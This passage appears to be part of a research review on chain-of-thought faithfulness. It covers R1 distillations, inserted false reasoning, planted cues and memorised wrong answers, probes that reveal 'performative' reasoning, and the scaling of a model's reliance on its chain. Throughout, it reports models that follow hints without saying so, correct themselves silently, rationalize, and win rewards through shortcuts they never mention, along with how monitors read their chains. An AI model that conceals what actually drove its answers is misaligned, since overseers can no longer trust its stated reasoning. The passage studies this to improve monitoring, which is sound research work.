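Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked eight models for an immediate answer to each question, then let them write a chain of thought and recorded how often the answer changed. The three R1 distillations changed their first answer 65 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for the instruction-tuned models and 24 per cent for the two reasoning-trained models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B. Most of the nine datasets test commonsense, reading or argument, where a chain of thought usually improves a conventional model's accuracy only slightly.

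The distilled models' first answers were about as accurate as blind guesses. All three models got 19 or 20 per cent right on commonsense questions with five options, and 47 or 48 per cent right on yes-or-no questions. A model that picks its first answer at random will change it 80 per cent of the time on five-option questions, 75 per cent on four-option questions and 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions, however it arrives at its final answer. So an average change rate of 65 per cent is roughly what one would expect if the first answers carried no information.

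The largest of these models is unlikely to have known so little. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, got 87 per cent of the commonsense questions right without a chain of thought. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B itself, also without a chain, got 86 per cent on reading comprehension questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. It probably had the knowledge but responded badly to some requests for an immediate answer, because its fine-tuning had taught it to think first.

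Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the distilled models start out more uncertain. They measure this with entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means an even spread over the options. On the commonsense questions, the distilled models started at 0.59 and the reasoning-trained ones at 0.13. But 0.59 is well short of an even spread, so the distilled models favoured some options, though not the right ones. A bias toward a particular letter would produce that pattern.

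The three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models can be compared at equal size. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

| Questions | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 19 → 86 | 84 → 87 | 85 → 84 |
| Yes-or-no (StrategyQA) | 47 → 78 | 73 → 81 | 71 → 78 |
| Stories about assigning people to tasks | 22 → 89 | 61 → 75 | 55 → 72 |
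| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38 → 61 | 40 → 64 | 42 → 63 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 37 → 80 | 40 → 93 | 32 → 89 |
| LSAT arguments | 79 → 85 | 86 → 92 | 85 → 91 |
| LSAT reading | 86 → 86 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 89 |

The distilled model gains far more accuracy from its chain than the RL-trained models do on the first three datasets, where its first answers were no better than guessing. On the other four, and on the two datasets left out of the table, it gains about as much as the RL-trained models or less. Accuracy doesn't capture every change, because a model may move from one wrong answer to another. Still, where the first answers were better than guessing, there is little sign that the distilled model depends on its chain more than the RL-trained models do.

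The case is stronger for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distillations, which scored near chance on nearly every dataset without a chain of thought and far above chance with one. In practice, they need the chain under this prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether they lost the ability to answer directly or still have it and didn't use it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain the difference they found, but their study tests neither. R1's outputs are full of worked procedures, so a model that imitates them may learn to apply procedures to questions that other models answer from memory. The distilled models also had no later training on human preferences, and such training can push a model towards chains of thought that people like to read.

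### Confidence during the chain

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked models' confidence in their final answers over the course of the chain of thought. The instruction-tuned models' confidence stayed mostly flat, except on the hard science questions, and Qwen3-32B's looked similar. QwQ-32B's confidence changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. The distilled models' confidence clearly rose, often jumping sharply near the end of the chain, and frequently on the very last step.

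Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole chain, but it could also occur because the last step usually states the conclusion. Once the chain includes the statement that the answer must be the bank, almost any model will assign a high probability to "bank". In that case, the jump shows that the answer matches the stated conclusion, but not that the earlier steps produced the answer. One could test this by deleting the concluding sentence, or by keeping it and deleting everything before it.

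In both R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the chain of thought seemed to steer the model towards a cued answer without acknowledging the cue. Confidence in the cued answer rose in much the same way over the course of the chain, whether or not the chain acknowledged the cue.

The low starting point in these plots was measured by asking for an immediate answer, the same method that gave chance-level results on commonsense questions, so it may have missed a preference that the cue had already created. Zaman and Srivastava avoid this problem by moving chains between hinted and plain prompts. They also found that chains that hid a hint carried some of its influence, though in conventional models.

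### Inserting false reasoning

Both of those methods observe the chain that a model wrote itself. A more direct test is to give the model reasoning it didn't write. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) does this with 7,186 problems across seven kinds of task, from mathematics and code to legal questions and reviews of scientific papers. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each problem. The researchers insert the argument directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the argument itself.

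A second use of o3, as the judge, records which answer each part of the output supports. The output counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- *Stance consistency*, written $\chi$: each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or says explicitly what was wrong with the earlier part. This must hold for the normal output $o$ and for the output after the insertion, $o'$.
- *Causal influence*, written $\kappa$: after the insertion, either the model's own reasoning or its final answer supports a different answer from before.

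The score is the share of problems on which

$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1,$$

counting only problems where the inserted argument contradicts the model's normal reasoning.

Suppose the model normally reasons its way to "kidney" on the erythropoietin question, and the researchers insert an argument for the liver. If the model continues that argument and answers "liver", it passes. If its reasoning supports the liver but it answers "kidney" without explanation, it fails on consistency. Han and colleagues call this a *silent correction*. If the model writes that the inserted argument confuses fetal and adult physiology and answers "kidney", it is consistent, but neither its reasoning nor its answer differs from the normal run, so by the published definition it fails on causal influence. It would have passed Xiong and colleagues' earlier test of false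 steps.

A high score therefore means that a model tends to follow bad reasoning coherently, which is a kind of reliance but not obviously a desirable one. The table compares the scores of the four R1 distillations that Han and colleagues tested with those of the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models.

| Model | All tasks (%) | Mathematics | Logic | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 29.5 | 82.1 | 70.6 |
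| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 79.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2 | 32.6 | 70.8 | 91.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5 | 31.3 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 38.0 | 72.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.5 | 16.1 | 8.6 | 39.6 |

The distilled models score about twice as high as the GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI trained with RL. But Qwen3-32B, also trained with RL, scores higher than all four distilled models, including the one of its own size, so training method alone can't explain the ranking.

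Response lengths help to explain Qwen3-32B's score. On the logic problems it normally averaged 1,608 tokens, but after the insertion it wrote only 47, which left almost no room to re-examine the argument. It apparently answered as if the inserted argument were its own completed reasoning. The R1 distillations wrote about 300 tokens after the insertion, so they had more opportunity to reach a different answer. Qwen3-8B's score is doubtful for a different reason. Its normal responses to the logic problems averaged just 98 tokens, and on the paper reviews it left its reasoning section empty so often that Han and colleagues dropped those results from their analysis.

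In all the models, most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, not from a lack of influence. The GPT-OSS models usually dropped the inserted argument immediately and moved to a different answer without saying what was wrong with the argument. The R1 and Qwen models tended to become inconsistent later, between their own new reasoning and the final explanation or answer. The later inconsistency is worse for an overseer because the model corrects itself silently, leaving a chain that argues for a different answer from the one it gives. A GPT-OSS chain that abruptly starts again may still show how the model reached its answer.

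### Planted cues and planted memories

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, interpret similar behaviour as a weakness. In one experiment, they let a model finish its chain of thought, add a sentence saying, for example, that a reliable expert favours option B, and have the model continue. In another, they fine-tune the model to memorize a wrong answer to a question and then ask it that question normally. They use only questions that the model had answered correctly. The R1 distillations followed both the inserted sentence and the memorized answer more often than the models that Wang and colleagues class as RL-trained.

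Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models rely on memory and have little confidence in their own reasoning, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on their reasoning. The results conflict less than the conclusions do, because a model can rely on what it has written and still be easy to divert to a different answer. If one late sentence in the chain can change the answer, the answer depends on the text of the chain, though perhaps not on the argument in it.

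The evidence about memory is harder to interpret. After the fine-tuning, the distilled models more often wrote a chain that argued for the memorized wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this *post-hoc explanation* because they think the model retrieves the answer and then makes up a justification. But the fine-tuning changed the same weights that the model uses to write its chain. It could have biased the reasoning towards the wrong answer, which the model then reached by following its chain. Giving the chain to the model as it was before the fine-tuning would help to distinguish these explanations.

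The comparison group is also mislabelled, because three of the four Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues class as RL-trained are distilled. A cleaner comparison comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which they trained further with outcome-based RL on mathematics and logic questions. In a test where an inserted sentence gave a different answer from the memorized one, the share of answers that followed the inserted sentence fell from 37.8 to 25.9 per cent after this training, and the share that followed the memorized answer fell from 38.1 to 26.2 per cent. So RL made this model harder to sway with either an inserted sentence or a memorized answer, which fits the idea that distillation alone leaves a model easily swayed.

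### Inside the distilled models

A model's internal activity can show whether information passes from the chain of thought to the answer. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for this transfer in the 1.5-, 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 distillations. They first measured how much the reasoning helps by comparing the models' accuracy with their accuracy when the reasoning was replaced by a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, reasoning raised the distilled models' accuracy by about 10 per cent and the full R1's by about 5 per cent. On a broader set of real user requests, the distilled models again gained more than R1, which gained only marginally.

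This is a rare direct comparison of distillations with R1, and it suggests that the small models need the thinking section more. But it doesn't measure all of their written reasoning, because the mathematics prompts told every model to reason step by step, and a model with an empty thinking section could still do that in its visible answer. R1 may be better at reasoning in the visible answer, or at answering without any written reasoning.

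Zhang and colleagues then examined *attention*, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Attention is divided among many components called heads. The distilled models directed a substantial share of their attention to the chain while writing their answers. As the answer progressed, the attention of some heads in the middle layers moved along the chain from its beginning, often stopping near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had begun to check its work.

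One of these heads helped to explain a mistake. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was simplifying an expression and should have got $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but it dropped the constant and answered $6r^2 - 4r$. In its chain, the model wrote "C is 0" without explanation. As it wrote those words, the head was attending strongly to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. The model had apparently confused the constant with the cubic term.

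Attention shows where information could come from, but not whether it changes the answer. To test that, Zhang and colleagues used *activation patching*, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another. For example, they paired a question asking whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides with the same question about a hexagon. Copying the values at the one word in the chain that names the answer moved the model's preference up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The effect at that word faded in the middle layers, just as an effect appeared at the words immediately before the final answer, which suggests that the model moves the information from the first position to the second in those layers.

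So these models' final answers depend at least partly on their chains. But the patched word is the chain's stated conclusion, so the experiment shows only that the final answer depends on that conclusion. This could be true even if none of the earlier steps affected the answer.

Wang and colleagues also patched R1-Distill-Llama-8B, after making it memorize wrong answers. They picked out the 5 per cent of heads whose activity best predicted whether the model would give the memorized answer. Restoring those heads to their values from the unaltered model brought back the original answer 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for randomly chosen heads. The most predictive heads were in layers 12 to 16, and the heads that Zhang and colleagues found following the chain in the same model were in layers 8 to 16. The chain and memory may therefore compete in this part of the network.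 This work shows that distilled models use their chains, but it doesn't establish that they use them more than other models do, because neither group patched the full R1 or any other RL-trained model.

### The models labelled "R1-32B" and "R1-70B"

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, claim that RL on reasoning tasks is what makes a model's chain genuine. They delete one sentence of a chain at a time and ask the model for the answer again. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the share that recover the answer on their own. Most of the 16 models they test score low on necessity, but three that they class as RL-trained score high. These are OpenAI's o4-mini and two models listed as DeepSeek-R1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which score 91 and 93 per cent on grade-school mathematics.

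The paper's methods section identifies the two DeepSeek models as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which had no RL of their own. Their results therefore don't support the claim that two companies independently achieved faithfulness through RL. If the scores are sound, imitation is enough to produce high necessity. RL could still matter indirectly, because an RL-trained checkpoint generated most of the examples that the distilled models imitated, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

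Some of Basu and Chakraborty's other labels are also questionable. They class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, although OpenAI trained it with RL. Its necessity was 0.3 per cent on sentiment and 10.9 per cent on mathematics. They class Grok-4's reasoning mode as not RL-trained because of how it behaves, while noting that its developer, xAI, hasn't disclosed the training. Using behaviour to assign the label makes the argument circular. Han and colleagues found that adding RL after supervised fine-tuning lowered their faithfulness score in two model families.

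Basu and Chakraborty's experiment on attention also mislabels R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as "DeepSeek-R1". They compared the final answer's attention to a real chain of thought with its attention to the same sentences in random order. They report the largest differences for "DeepSeek-R1", but its average difference over five tasks is about 10 percentage points, the same as for Qwen3-8B.

The necessity scores themselves also look wrong. On the sentiment task, a model says whether a film review is positive or negative, and the review stays in the prompt throughout. A model that guessed at random would change its answer half the time, yet o4-mini changed its answer 88 per cent of the time when one sentence of its reasoning was removed. In the sufficiency test, which gave it one sentence of reasoning and the whole review, it recovered its original answer in only 1.6 per cent of cases. A capable model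 is unlikely to do so much worse than chance. It is more likely that many of its replies contained no readable answer, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the allowed length, and that the scoring counted those replies as changes. The two distilled models also scored below 50 per cent on sufficiency for sentiment, at 44 and 40 per cent, so the same fault may have inflated their necessity scores.

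## Does faithfulness change with model size?

The effect of model size on disclosure is unsettled. Larger models often disclose more, but they also differ in training, and the apparent effect depends on how parameters are counted. The effect on reliance is clearer. A larger model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so how much it needs its chain of thought depends on how hard the task is for that model.

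### Disclosure

Young concludes that size matters little. He fitted a straight line to his models' faithfulness rates against the logarithm of their active parameter counts, and the line explains only 7 per cent of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.07$).

Mixture-of-experts models have both an active and a total parameter count, and the fit between model size and faithfulness depends heavily on which one is used. The table repeats the fit with Young's published figures for the eleven models of known size.

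| Faithfulness rate | $R^2$, active parameters | $R^2$, total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet as judge, all switched answers pooled | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Sonnet as judge, five hints weighted equally | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Keyword method, all switched answers pooled | 0.02 | 0.49 |

With eleven models, an $R^2$ below about 0.36 could easily arise by chance, so only the two large values suggest a real relationship. Under Sonnet, five of the six highest-scoring models have more than 100 billion total parameters, and none of the lower-scoring models of known size do.

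The relationship between model size and disclosure doesn't show that size causes disclosure. The large models are also the most accurate, and weaker models probably switch answers by accident more often, which lowers their raw disclosure rates. The relationship also weakens when all five hints count equally, so part of it comes from which hints the large models follow. Young's data are compatible with either a moderate effect of size or no effect.

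Young's closest thing to a controlled comparison of size is between two models from the Allen Institute for AI. As judged by Sonnet, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think disclosed 56.9 per cent of the hints it followed, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1-32B-Think disclosed 81.0 per cent. But the smaller model scored higher under the keyword method. The larger model is also a later version, and in Young's data newer models disclosed more even when they were no larger. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beat R1 by 15 points with the same number of active parameters, and Qwen3.5-27B beat the slightly larger QwQ-32B by 12. QwQ-32B also scored 24.7 points below OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which is the same size, so models of equal size can differ by as much as the two OLMo models do.

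The R1 distillations are better for comparing sizes because DeepSeek trained them all on the same examples. In the cue tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillations disclosed a professor's opinion about equally often, but the 32-billion-parameter model disclosed the metadata cue far more often. Any effect of size on disclosure therefore seems to depend on the cue.

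Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found no advantage for the larger model across a much wider range of sizes. They compared instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B on two-option MMLU questions. A monitor read the chain of thought each model wrote when the prompt contained a cue, then predicted the model's answer without the cue. The smallest and largest models both scored 35 per cent, measured as the square root of g-mean².

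A score of 35 per cent is low, since a monitor that raised no false alarms would get it by detecting only 12 per cent of the influenced answers. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. The 30-billion-parameter model cited the cue as an influence more often than the largest model did, both when the cue had affected the answer and when it hadn't.

Hase and Potts then trained the models to disclose a cue's influence. When a chain misled the monitor, the model rewrote it to state that influence. Training made the successful rewrites more likely and the misleading originals less likely. On kinds of cue not used in training, the smallest model's score rose to 61 per cent and the largest model's to 70, although the largest did not clearly beat the middle one. So larger models may be easier to train to disclose, but may not disclose more by default. The models were ordinary instruction-tuned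 ones and did not use long reasoning.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) cites a third result that points the other way. On the benchmark MonitorBench (2026), more capable models were less monitorable overall, although monitorability was higher when the deciding factors shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. Capability usually grows with size, but the two are not the same, and Young's most accurate model was also his most faithful.

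### Rationalization without planted hints

All of these tests plant a cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for influences that nobody had planted. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate session, whether Y is larger than X. The correct answers are opposite, so if a model answers "No" both times, at least one of its two arguments must be wrong.

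Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers about the relative positions of the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it compared the hemispheres and correctly answered "No" in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "No" in 126 of 200. In one of those 126 attempts, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection it did not raise when answering the first question.

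Arcuschin and colleagues put 4,834 such pairs to fifteen deployed models and one pretrained model, sampling ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

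OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49 per cent, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 at 7.42 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.37 per cent, or about 18 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had a rate of 0.04 per cent, or two pairs.

These results do not establish that only small models rationalize. GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 3.5 are conventional models whose sizes are undisclosed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a conventional model that Google marketed as its larger one, had a rate of 6.54 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell from 1.84 per cent in ordinary use to 0.04 per cent with thinking turned on, even though its size was the same. Some of that drop occurred because the model, with a short thinking budget, declined some questions for lack of information. With a much longer budget, it made up reasons to answer them, and its rate rose slightly.

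Knowledge is another confound, because a model that can correctly locate both places will get both questions right and show no bias towards "No". Arcuschin and colleagues answer that their measure doesn't simply follow accuracy: Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking but had a quarter of its rate of unfaithfulness. They concede that rewording a question might change which facts a model retrieves, in which case the chain would accurately reflect those facts, even if they were wrong. But they also found preliminary evidence against this explanation, which is that the models' internal activity partly encoded the bias before any reasoning began.

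R1's 0.37 per cent isn't comparable to its hint-test scores of 39 or 75 per cent, because the denominators differ. A hint test counts only answers that the hint changed. Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, so a model whose own bias rarely affects its answers will score well even if it never mentions that bias.

### The inverse-scaling dispute

The argument about how model size relates to reliance on chain of thought predates reasoning models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared the answers that Anthropic's chat models gave with and without a chain of thought. They reasoned that if the chain rarely changed the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on it.

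Lanham and colleagues found that chain-of-thought reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's on seven of eight multiple-choice tasks. On six of them, it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than those of any other size, including smaller ones. The reasoning hardly improved the smaller models' accuracy, and the researchers suspect that these models were not yet able to use it.

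They also set addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers to control the difficulty. The chain mattered less as models grew, and at any given size it mattered less for easier sums. They explained that a model has little use for the steps if it can already work out the answer. They called the pattern *inverse scaling*, the term for a property that gets worse as models grow, and suggested choosing a less capable model when a faithful explanation is important.

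The measure has a built-in link to accuracy, however. Suppose that a model is right on a share $a$ of questions without a chain and on a share $b$ with one. Its answer can only have changed on a question where at least one of the two attempts was wrong, so

$$\text{share of answers changed} \le (1-a) + (1-b).$$

On the easier of two sets of school science questions, Lanham and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model got 96 per cent right both with and without a chain of thought. Its answers could differ only where at least one was wrong, so the chain could have changed at most 8 per cent of them. On algebra problems, the model got 28 per cent right without a chain and 43 per cent with one, which is low enough that the chain could have changed every answer. A model can therefore get a low reliance score simply because it is good at the task.

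In the smallest models, the distortion comes from a bias towards particular answers. A weak model that favours option A whatever the question will give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so its answer will seem not to depend on its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the test on other model families, including Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and corrected for this kind of bias. According to Xin, the small models then looked much less unfaithful, and the corrected score correlated closely with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$). This raised the question of whether the test measures faithfulness or only capability.

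The reply doesn't refute Lanham and colleagues' basic observation that large models need a chain less often on easy tasks. But that observation doesn't show whether a model that could manage without its chain ignores the chain when it has one. Testing this requires changing the chain and seeing what happens to the answer.

### Following an edited step

Xin did this with a puzzle in which every step has exactly one right result. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, and the model receives a list of swaps and writes out the contents of all four boxes after each one. In the edited version, the prompt supplies the first few steps, but the last of them shows the same letters in an incorrect arrangement. The model continues from there.

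Here is an invented example with four swaps, edited at the second step:

| Step | Boxes swapped | True contents | Contents after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D | **D C A B** (planted) |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | A C D B | A C B D |

A model that works from the written contents will finish with A C B D. A model that has tracked the letters internally could ignore the planted line and finish with A C D B. Any other result means the model made an error. Xin defines the *follows-edit rate* as the share of edited runs that end in A C B D.

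Xin tested 25 open models on 1,800 puzzles with 2 to 24 swaps. The table gives percentages for the post-trained Qwen3 models. Random guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time, since four letters can be arranged in 24 ways.

| Qwen3 model | Own steps correct up to the edit point | Follows the edit | Correct without steps, two swaps | Correct without steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
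| 0.6B | 22.5 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.7B | 93.4 | 85.4 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| 4B | 96.2 | 91.3 | 46.3 | 4.8 |
| 8B | 88.8 | 94.1 | 44.7 | 5.1 |
| 14B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 58.3 | 3.9 |

The base models rose from 16 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 97 per cent at 14 billion. Google's Gemma 3 rose from 27 to 98 per cent between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 models from 7 to 73 per cent between 1 and 8 billion. Xin concludes that larger models rely more on their reasoning steps, which is the opposite of inverse scaling.

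The rise may reflect competence more than reliance. To follow an edit, a model has to carry out the remaining swaps correctly, and small models can't do that. Across all 25 models, the follows-edit rate correlates almost perfectly (0.99) with how often a model's own steps were correct up to the edit point. Xin tries to control for this by counting only puzzles where the model's own steps were correct up to that point, and size still makes a difference. But this check doesn't cover the swaps after the edit. With twelve swaps left, a model that trusted every written line but got 3 per cent of its steps wrong would follow the edit only 69 per cent of the time.

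If small models relied on their written steps less than larger models did, they should sometimes have ignored the planted line and reached the true sequence. No model did so in more than 6 per cent of edited runs. The smallest Qwen3 base model followed the edit 16 per cent of the time and produced some other wrong sequence 77 per cent of the time. There is therefore little sign that models of any size bypassed the written steps, though the larger ones made fewer mistakes when using them.

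The result is strong for the capable models. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps, and with steps the largest followed nearly every edit. Qwen3-14B could solve 58 per cent of the two-swap puzzles, which make up a sixth of the total, without writing anything. It failed to follow only about 0.4 per cent of all edits, so it must have followed at least 97 per cent of those in two-swap puzzles. It therefore used the written step even on puzzles where it could often have done without it.

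Post-training made little difference on this task. From 4 billion parameters up, the base and post-trained Qwen3 models were within 3 points of each other, counting only puzzles where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit point. The five post-trained models are also unusually well suited to a comparison across sizes, because Alibaba distilled them all from its flagships. But Xin turned their thinking mode off, so the experiment doesn't directly test the long chains that reasoning models write. It also stops at 14 billion parameters, uses one kind of puzzle, and runs the largest models in a compressed 4-bit form. In Qwen3-4B, that compression lowered the follows-edit rate by about 4 points.

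Xin reports that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal inserted errors into mathematical chains and found that larger models lost much less accuracy, which seems to conflict with Xin's own result. But an arithmetic error usually contradicts something in the question, so a capable model can recompute that one quantity, whereas to reject a planted box arrangement it has to redo every swap from the start. A model can therefore be good at catching local errors and still depend on the text for everything it can't easily check.

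### Reading the answer early

The R1 distillations let researchers vary size in actual reasoning models. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used the four built on Qwen models, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with the updated full R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They wanted to know how early in a chain each model had settled on its answer, and whether the text showed it. They had three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain:

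- A *probe*, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.
- *Forced answering*, which cuts the chain short and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text so far and could say that the model hadn't yet committed itself.

When the probe can predict the model's answer long before the monitor can, the model is deliberating in writing over a question it may already have settled. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning. In one example, R1 went over all four options of a history question three times while the probe's confidence in the eventual answer stayed above 90 per cent.

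On MMLU questions, the probe's accuracy at the start of the chain was higher in larger models. It was high almost from the first step for the full R1, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation it began near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the chain. The gap between probe and monitor was also smaller in the small models, particularly early on, so their text lagged less behind their internal state. Once R1's text began to catch up, it did so faster.

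Faithfulness doesn't change smoothly with size across the distilled models, which were made with nearly the same recipe. The only clear change comes between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models were largely similar, which a simple account based on size doesn't easily explain.

The next clear change is between the 32-billion-parameter distillation and R1, which differ in base model and training as well as size. R1 has 21 times as many total parameters but only slightly more active ones. Its advantage could come from the extra knowledge a larger network can store, from its training, or both.

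An early answer also doesn't prove that the model made no use of its chain, since it may lean towards B, check the other options properly and end with B. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, a probe that detects what the model knows will also predict its final answer. The probe's high early accuracy on R1 therefore partly reflects the same link between a model's accuracy and its apparent reliance on the chain as in Lanham and colleagues' test. Boppana and colleagues do have evidence that some of the deliberation is real. In R1's MMLU chains, second thoughts and sudden realizations were about half as frequent per step when the probe was confident throughout.

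Their data also bear on the chance-level first answers that Lewis-Lim and colleagues got from the distilled models. In the distilled models, forced answers stayed about equally inaccurate throughout the chain, while the probe became more accurate. Forced answering did better relative to the probe in larger models. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the abrupt request for an answer is unlike anything the model would normally write. If so, forced answers underestimate what a small distilled model has worked out and make it look more dependent on the rest of its chain than it is.

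### Whether the task needs written steps

Xin's result and *Reasoning Theater* come from different kinds of task, which may explain why they seem to point in opposite directions. MMLU questions mostly call for recall, whereas none of Xin's models could solve a puzzle with four or more swaps without writing out the steps. R1's behavior also varies with the questions. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster or slower the probe gained accuracy than the monitor as the chain went on, a difference that is near zero when the text and the internal state advance together. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder, graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

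For a fixed task, the need for written steps probably rises and then falls as models grow. A very small model can't do the task even with written steps, a somewhat larger one can do it only with them, and an even larger one can do it with or without them. For harder tasks, this rise and fall occur at larger model sizes. Lanham and colleagues' multiple-choice tasks mostly show the fall, with a peak at 13 billion parameters, and Xin's longer puzzles show the rise. This pattern also fits the exception in MonitorBench and the finding by Emmons and colleagues that Gemini models hid little when a task required them to reason in writing.

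On the two-swap puzzles, however, Qwen3-14B needed the steps less but did not use them any less. Xin expects reliance on short chains to decline as larger models solve more of these puzzles internally, but the data up to 14 billion parameters don't yet show a decline. *Reasoning Theater* doesn't show one either, because reading a model's answer early can reveal that the model might not need its chain, but not what it would do if the chain said something else. In the *RFEval* tests, Qwen3-32B usually followed an inserted argument even on questions it could answer correctly by itself.

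Comparing a small model with a large one on the same questions varies both the model's size and how hard the questions are for it. R1 may differ from its 7-billion-parameter distillation on MMLU mainly because MMLU is easy for R1. Boppana and colleagues couldn't test the distillations on GPQA because it was so hard for the small ones that their choices collapsed onto particular options. How long a model reasons can also matter, and OpenAI has measured a trade-off between model size and reasoning effort in its own models. The box-swap test avoids part of the problem, since a researcher can add swaps until a given model fails without written steps. Xin ran it on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card, so it would be easy to run on the smaller R1 distillations with their thinking left on.

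## What does outcome-based reinforcement learning do to faithfulness in small models?

Outcome-based RL could raise, lower or leave unchanged how often a model discloses its use of a hint, because the reward depends only on the answer. GRPO applies each output's advantage to every token, including those in the chain of thought. If two chains reach the same answer and only one mentions the hint, training reinforces both equally. Disclosure therefore changes only if it tends to occur more or less often with right answers. It could rise if commenting on everything in the prompt helps a model avoid mistakes, and it could fall if a model can get the reward by using a shortcut it doesn't mention. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets up the second case with arithmetic problems that include a professor's guess, which is right 75 per cent of the time. A model that copies the guess gets the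 reward on those problems without doing any arithmetic or mentioning the professor. Most training data contains no planted hints, however, so any change in how a model handles them is a side effect.

### The effect of the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju measured this side effect in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They took two distilled models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, and trained copies of each on different data for 800 steps. The data were 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems and 5,000 instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks whether the response meets stated requirements. They rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

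Tests during training gave the models wrong hints, including a professor's opinion, leaked grader code and a stolen answer. A separate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, served as the monitor and read their chains of thought. The table gives the change in g-mean² (the monitor's true-positive rate times its true-negative rate), averaged over the two tested models.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
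|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
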